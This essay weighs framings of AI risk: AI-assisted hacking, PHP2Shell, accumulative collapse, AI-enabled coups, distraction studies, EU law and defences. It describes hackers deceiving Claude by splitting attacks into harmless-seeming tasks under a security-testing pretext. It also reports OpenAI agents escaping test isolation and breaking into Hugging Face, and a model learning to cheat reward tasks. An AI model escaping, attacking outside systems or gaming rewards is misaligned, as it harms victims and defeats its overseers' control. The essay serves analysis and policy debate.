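In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, writing attack code and sorting through stolen data.

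The hackers' software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless by themselves and gave them to several copies of Claude. The hackers told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, building an attack and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. People also chose the targets and decided which data to take.

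The 80–90% therefore measures how much of the labour Claude did. Responsibility lies with the people who ordered the attack, used an AI system to carry it out, and got the stolen data. Claude was also unreliable. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. But they relied mostly on free, widely available hacking tools, and Anthropic concludes that groups with less skill and money could now run similar operations. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells AI for defence, though it was also admitting that hackers had fooled its own product.

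Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the account holders used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 6.5% used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. Anthropic rated 33% of the account holders as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. The least skilled used about 16 different techniques on average, not many fewer than the 20 or so used by the most skilled, which suggests that AI was supplying much of the expertise.

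The rise from 33% to 56% is in the share of accounts that were higher-risk, not in the number of attacks. If Anthropic had examined 100 higher-risk and 200 lower-risk accounts in the first period, then 100 and 79 in the second, the share would have risen by the same amount with no increase in higher-risk accounts. Anthropic also included only accounts it knew enough about to assess, and better detection could change which accounts those were. The figures are decent evidence that some attackers now use AI for harder tasks, but they don't measure how much more damage those attackers do.

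### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on someone else's server (remote code execution, or RCE). According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), one of the flaws occurs when a request reaches PHP's memory limit at a particular moment. PHP can then leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid, which corrupts its memory.

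AI helped show how dangerous the flaws were. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside audit found signs of one flaw in 2024. PHP's security team knew of no way to run commands through it and worried that a fix would break other software, so the work stalled repeatedly. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers at Calif then developed working attacks with AI's help. The researchers told the PHP Foundation, and the biggest web hosts received fixes before the public did.

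Some attackers started days before the patches were released, with the first attempts on 17 October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. By the next day, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts and Japanese banks had gone offline, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that no attack had yet worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

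There was still no sign of mass exploitation on 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries. A researcher had confirmed 35 successful attacks, all on decoy servers he had made easy to attack. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn a claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.

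Two days later, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) described an attack that the security company Dream had observed on 25 October. The attacker, whom Dream suspects of links to China, found about 19,000 exposed firewalls, narrowed the list to 240 that looked vulnerable, and gained full control of 25, including three in an environment affiliated with the US government. Dream infers that the attacker used AI, based on the style of nearly 40 scripts and on AI tools on the attacker's machines, including Claude Code. This was a targeted attack rather than a mass one. It had already happened when SC Media UK found no public reports of a successful attack on a real victim, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has broken in.

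The repairs were also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws in November, including one that an October patch had only partly closed. Days later, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026), another flaw reopened the October attack path.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. No mass attack occurred, but that can't settle the question, because the result would be the same whether the danger had been small or the rush to patch had worked. Whittaker credits the secret early fixes but also luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Future flaws may be easier to exploit.

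### Decisive and accumulative risk

A society that recovers from one such emergency might not recover from a long series of them. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A decisive risk is an abrupt, overwhelming event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk is a build-up of smaller failures that weaken society until it can't recover from a further shock. Kasirzadeh associates takeover with decisive risk, but the path to takeover could also be gradual. In Cotra's route, for instance, agents would gain power inside an AI company step by step.

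Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices are part of nearly everything people do. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals hack mirrors and refrigerators and use networks of hijacked devices to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do, and people censor themselves. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs.

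Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and people riot. Years of propaganda have left them unwilling to trust anyone who tries to restore order. Errors in AI systems spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover. AI systems do much of the damage, but none of them ends up in charge.

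The scenario doesn't illustrate a small final shock well, because simultaneous attacks on the power grids of three continents would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society. The earlier failures matter mainly because they stop people from repairing the damage, so the argument depends on how well societies recover.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each failure destroys d points of a society's capacity to cope, out of 100, and people repair a fraction r of all outstanding damage before the next failure. The damage just after the nth failure is

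Dₙ = (d/r)(1 − (1 − r)ⁿ)

which levels off at d/r. If each failure costs 10 points and people repair half the damage each time, the total never exceeds 20. If they repair only a tenth, it climbs towards 100. Now suppose that society collapses once the damage passes 60, and that a blackout costs 35 points. The society that repairs half its damage can survive the blackout at any time. The society that repairs a tenth would reach about 66 if the blackout came after four ordinary failures, and would collapse. These numbers are invented, but they show that failures do not become a catastrophe just by being numerous. They have to arrive faster than people can repair them.

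Kasirzadeh expects repair to get harder as damage builds up. That could happen if one system's failure stops people from fixing another, as when a blackout cuts off the phones that engineers need to restore power. It could also happen if many organisations depend on the same few repairers. According to Whittaker, PHP receives more and more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same.

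Failures can also make societies better at recovering, because people learn from them. OpenAI required stronger isolation for risky tests after its agents escaped. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries but expects fragility to grow overall. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast harm can spread, but it is also evidence of recovery. It killed millions of people, but civilisation did not collapse, and the same connections that spread the virus helped scientists share its genetic sequence and develop vaccines within a year.

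No one has measured whether AI-related failures are reducing the capacity to recover. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to model these feedbacks, test the models against history and identify the early warning signs. Kasirzadeh also does not specify the critical thresholds, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since any calm period could count as a temporary recovery. The individual failures are real or plausible, and a combination of them could certainly kill many people, but the claim that they would add up to an irreversible collapse is conjecture.

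### Seizing power with AI

A few people could also use AI to take power for themselves. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could do this in an established democracy. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the state, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse.

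Advanced AI could remove that check. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them, or developers could give those systems secret loyalties. A few insiders could also keep exclusive access to systems that are better than any human at developing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to...* (Wiblin, 2025) describes how plotters could subvert an existing army or build an AI-controlled force of their own, and how an elected leader could use AI to remove the limits on their power.

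Nobody is known to have staged such a coup, and the argument depends on AI systems surpassing the best human experts in these fields and on people giving those systems control of weapons and government. The espionage operation offers some support for one premise, because Claude did work that would otherwise have needed a team of skilled hackers, any of whom might have refused or talked. The attackers had to deceive Claude about what it was doing, so a model's refusals could hinder plotters, but they would not stop people who control the model's training.

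Calling this an AI takeover would hide who is responsible. If a general orders armed robots to occupy a parliament and they obey, the robots have not malfunctioned, and the general should stand trial. Better alignment with the user's wishes would not have helped, because it also makes a system more obedient to plotters. Davidson and colleagues aim their remedies at people with too much control. They want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, check systems for secret loyalties and share access to their best systems among several parties, and they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier.

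### How the harms compare

| Harm | Who acts | What must go wrong | Can people reverse it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack by people using AI | Criminals or states | The target's defences fail | Usually, but not deaths or the loss of secrets | Many documented cases |
| Accumulating failures | Many people and AI systems, with no common plan | Damage builds up faster than people repair it | Single failures usually, a general collapse perhaps not | Real failures, but no measured build-up |
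| Coup using AI | A small group or one person | AI replaces the people who could have refused to take part | With difficulty, because the new rulers would need few supporters | Arguments and some relevant abilities, but no known case |
| AI takeover | AI systems | Capable, misaligned systems gain access, persist and outgrow the human response | No, if the systems can keep their power | Incidents that bear mainly on the early conditions |

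One of these harms can also lead to another. Accumulated failures could leave governments too weak to stop a coup or an AI takeover. Someone who used AI to seize a country would have to trust the AI systems with its weapons and administration, and would have few people left to monitor them. If those systems were misaligned, they could then keep the power for themselves.

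## What the wording does to attention, law and defence

Critics of takeover talk say it draws attention away from the harm AI already causes. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find this complaint in a *Nature* editorial and in remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, and restate it as an argument with two premises. The first is that discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. The second is that anything with these effects distracts people from the harm caused by today's AI.

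Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future problems. Uuk, one of the co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Their reply shows that the critics haven't proved their claim of distraction, but it doesn't disprove that claim.

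### Experiments on distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In later experiments, participants also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter.

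The alarming headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | AI's ability to cause them rose 0.18 points out of 5 |
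| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Their impact fell 0.42 points out of 10, a borderline result |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | No clear effect on ability, likelihood or impact |

The fall in May is the only real sign of distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5) would look significant at the usual 5% level even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the fall was just short of significant. In June the same rating rose by 0.11, with a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as May's is unlikely.

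These results concern people's opinions. A person can rate two dangers highly at once, but a ministry with a fixed budget has to take money from one project to fund another. The participants also read a handful of headlines once, whereas politicians hear from lobbyists for years. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about budgets or legislation, and the paper's title is broader than its findings. Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich that talk of distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

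A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), also treats the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals. It leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

Later research suggests that existential risk does not attract much attention. In October 2025, for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes, none of which was hacking. The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether they then signed a petition or called a politician.

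News coverage shows a similar order. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined reporting in 27 countries and found existential risks fifth among six categories, well behind social and legal ones. That was before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. In July and August 2026, the polling company Engagious ran focus groups in which American conservatives and liberals turned dials to rate what they heard. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story worked with both groups. It started with jobs, children and privacy, then moved to the Hugging Face attack and finally to future catastrophes. Focus groups are small, but in this case, at least, warnings about present harms and catastrophe reinforced each other.

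A longer discussion can change minds more than five headlines can. At the Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. But the survey was about existential risk, so it can't show whether the audience came to care less about anything else. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people who see AI as a risk more strongly prefer safety-oriented regulation, though this is only a correlation.

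Experts worry about both subjects. When Saeri and colleagues asked them to pick their three main concerns from 24 risks, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, and 21.6% chose dangerous AI capabilities.

### What each wording hides

Suppose one newspaper reports the Hugging Face incident as "Rogue AI escapes and attacks company" and another as "OpenAI left hole in test system". Readers of the first headline learn nothing about the shared password or the alert staff received two weeks before the attack, and may conclude that nobody could have prevented it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* accepts that attributing values and intent to a model can absolve the people who built it. Khlaaf shares this worry, and Thickstun adds that a frightening story can advertise the product.

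The second headline names the company and suggests a repair, but leaves out why the agents were looking for a flaw. OpenAI's staff had already rebuilt the package service, but agents got out through a different flaw a day after testing resumed. Security teams are used to attackers who have a motive and might fear prison. The agents' motive came from training, so repairing the service could not remove it.

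Platformer's column is mostly about people who dismissed the attack as marketing, or as a program doing what its programmers told it to. It argues that these replies give people an excuse to stop thinking. (The column discloses that the columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic.) The marketing theory is weak for the reasons already given, but the column is a little hard on people who object to words like "rogue", since they can still want OpenAI to fix its training.

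A plainer sentence avoids both problems: "OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test that OpenAI had failed to isolate." This states who was responsible, what failed and what the agents did, without using "takeover" or "ordinary security".

### Two institutes with new names

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He told the centre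 to concentrate on demonstrable risks, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, and on backdoors in foreign AI.

Work on systems that misbehave without an attacker continued after both changes. The British institute published its study of whether models could copy themselves two months after its renaming, and has since tested whether models take unauthorised actions. The American centre is part of NIST, which asked about misaligned models as well as hijacked ones in its 2026 notice on agents.

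Bias is one of the present harms that critics of existential-risk talk most want governments to address. The British government excluded it from the institute's focus while moving towards the language of security rather than takeover. The new names probably followed from changes in political priorities and did not cause them, but talk of "security" can also leave out present harms.

### How EU law treats attacks and loss of control

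The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The rules for high-risk systems cover much the same attacks as a textbook on adversarial machine learning. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must, where appropriate, guard against poisoned training data, poisoned components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. This part of the article concerns "unauthorised third parties". A separate paragraph covers errors and faults that occur without an attacker.

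The bank's fraud detector would not benefit. The Act counts credit scoring as high-risk but expressly leaves out systems that detect financial fraud.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have wider duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect their models' cybersecurity and report serious incidents. Most of them have signed a code of practice that sets out how to comply. CSET explains that under the code they must always assess harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as loss of control and cyber offence. They must repeat the process until every risk is acceptable.

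| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models released earlier | Generally from 2 August 2027 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

The dates for general-purpose models come from WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and those for high-risk systems from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. By those dates, the rules on loss of control are in force, while the ones that name poisoning and manipulated inputs are not. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 for practical reasons, not because concern about loss of control distracted it from attacks, as a critic might claim.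 The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments, which made the rules harder to comply with than the EU had expected.

The first big test of these powers involves both subjects. In October 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the break-ins by their agents, because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, and that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

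Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, or $1.5 billion on sales of $50 billion.

The Commission may not get that far, because the Act exempts research and some lawyers doubt it covers incidents during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The exemption seems to fit OpenAI's research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when it took part in the attack. OpenAI could also point out that the attack happened in July, before the Commission had enforcement powers, although the duties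 already applied to new models.

### Schneier and Toner on what to do

Two essays from July 2026 draw nearly opposite lessons from the Hugging Face attack. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier compares AI models to genies that grant a wish in a way nobody wanted. He thinks this will always be possible because people can't fully specify a goal in words. He also calls export controls, compulsory off switches and pauses in research futile. Smaller models with better software around them can match the leading ones, he argues, and anyone can download a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3. Most restrictions, he adds, are national and don't affect models that people run on their own computers.

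Restrictions can also weaken defenders, as Hugging Face found when American models refused to analyse the attack. Schneier wants the US government to promise not to ban models with advanced hacking abilities.

Helen Toner, who directs CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, calls for more oversight in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026). She points out that the public learned of the attack only because the two companies chose to disclose it. The US government had begun to insist on tests before a model's release, but this model was still inside the company. Toner compares AI developers to laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, where the work is dangerous whether or not anyone sells the result. She suggests that companies regularly run the usual release tests on their best internal models, perhaps every three months. Later, governments could require incident reports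 or station examiners inside AI companies, as they do at large banks.

Schneier is convincing about defenders but goes too far when he calls all control futile. OpenAI's ordinary product safeguards, for instance, could have made its agents far less likely to attack outside computers. His argument also depends on how quickly abilities spread. It applies least to unreleased models, which only a few companies have and which Toner wants regulators to see.

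Her proposal has problems too. Agents left their first note in OpenAI's package service on 12 May and broke into Hugging Face 60 days later, on 11 July, so a test every three months could have missed the whole episode. The agents escaped during the kind of test that companies run before release, so more tests of powerful models would mean more chances to escape unless companies isolate the models better first.

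A government could adopt much of both proposals by inspecting the leading developers and letting defenders use strong models. Both essays accept that a model can do serious harm with no human attacker, and neither uses the word "takeover". People can agree on what happened and describe it in similar terms but still disagree about policy.

### Which defences serve both concerns

| Defence | Against human attackers | Against a misaligned system |
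|---|---|---|
| Isolation and narrow permissions | Limits what a hijacked agent can reach | Limits what the agent can reach by itself |
| Protection of weights | Stops or slows theft | Stops or slows self-copying |
| Checks on training data | Can find poison | Can find poison from another AI system, but not most accidental causes |
| Incident reporting | Warns other possible victims | Reveals bad tendencies and failed safeguards |
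| Robust image classifiers | Makes evasion harder | Almost nothing |
| Limits on queries | Slows copying and practice attacks | Very little |

Isolation and narrow permissions address both concerns best because they work regardless of who chose the goal. If Maya's email assistant can't send files to strangers, a thief can't use it to steal the price list, and the assistant couldn't steal it either if it were misaligned. These limits also make the assistant less useful.

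Protecting weights works in a similar way. Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, as RAND's higher security levels require, delays a spy and a self-copying model equally. It does nothing to stop a misaligned system that stays where it is and gains influence inside the company, as in Cotra's route to takeover.

Checks on training data protect less evenly against attacks and misalignment. They might catch a saboteur's documents, but OpenAI's research model picked up its bad habits from tasks that rewarded cheating. To find such tasks, developers have to check the tasks and the scoring as well as the text. These additional checks are mainly a defence against misalignment, although they also improve the product.

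Incident reporting helps only after something has gone wrong, but that happens often. After Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI took another four days to realise that the agents were probably its own. A confidential reporting system might have connected the two investigations sooner. It would also help in this way after an ordinary criminal attack on two companies.

A robust image classifier helps a self-driving car read a road sign with stickers on it. This may save lives, which is reason enough to fund such classifiers, but it does almost nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

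Query limits mainly protect the developer's income, and they don't do it very well. The three companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude made about 16.5 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, or roughly 690 per account. Many honest customers use a model more than that. A limit tight enough to stop the copying would have driven those customers away, so developers also need to spot accounts that work together. Query limits wouldn't affect a misaligned agent inside the company, since it isn't a customer.

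### When the wording changes a budget

Suppose a government fund can pay for three projects, each of which costs $10 million. All the benefits here are invented:

| Project | Ordinary losses prevented | Reduction in the chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation for agents in public services | $40 million | 1 in a million |
| Robust image classifiers | $15 million | None |
| Inspections of unreleased models | $5 million | 1 in a million |

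The total benefit of a project is

B = S + rH

where S is the ordinary losses it prevents, r is the reduction in the chance of takeover, and H is the harm a takeover would do, in dollars.

With $10 million, the fund should choose isolation whether or not it counts takeover. Isolation prevents the most ordinary losses, and no other project reduces the chance of takeover more. With $30 million it can pay for everything. The wording matters only if it has $20 million. After paying for isolation, a fund that thinks of its job as ordinary security will choose the classifiers, which prevent $10 million more in ordinary losses than the inspections do. A fund that counts takeover will choose the inspections if

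H / 1,000,000 > $10 million,

that is, if a takeover would do more than $10 trillion of harm. The world economy produces over $100 trillion a year, so almost anyone who accepts the one in a million will choose the inspections.

The word "takeover" can also lead to a bad choice. A fund that cared only about takeover would see no difference between isolation and inspections. If it had only $10 million and picked the inspections, it would give up $35 million of ordinary protection and gain no extra protection against takeover.

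The one-in-a-million figure is the weak point, because nobody knows how to measure it. If inspections reduced the chance of takeover by only one in a billion, H would have to exceed $10,000 trillion for inspections to beat the classifiers, and a fund that put the harm at ten years of world output would choose the classifiers instead. People who want the inspections therefore need evidence that they would make a takeover less likely, and giving the danger a more alarming name doesn't provide that evidence.
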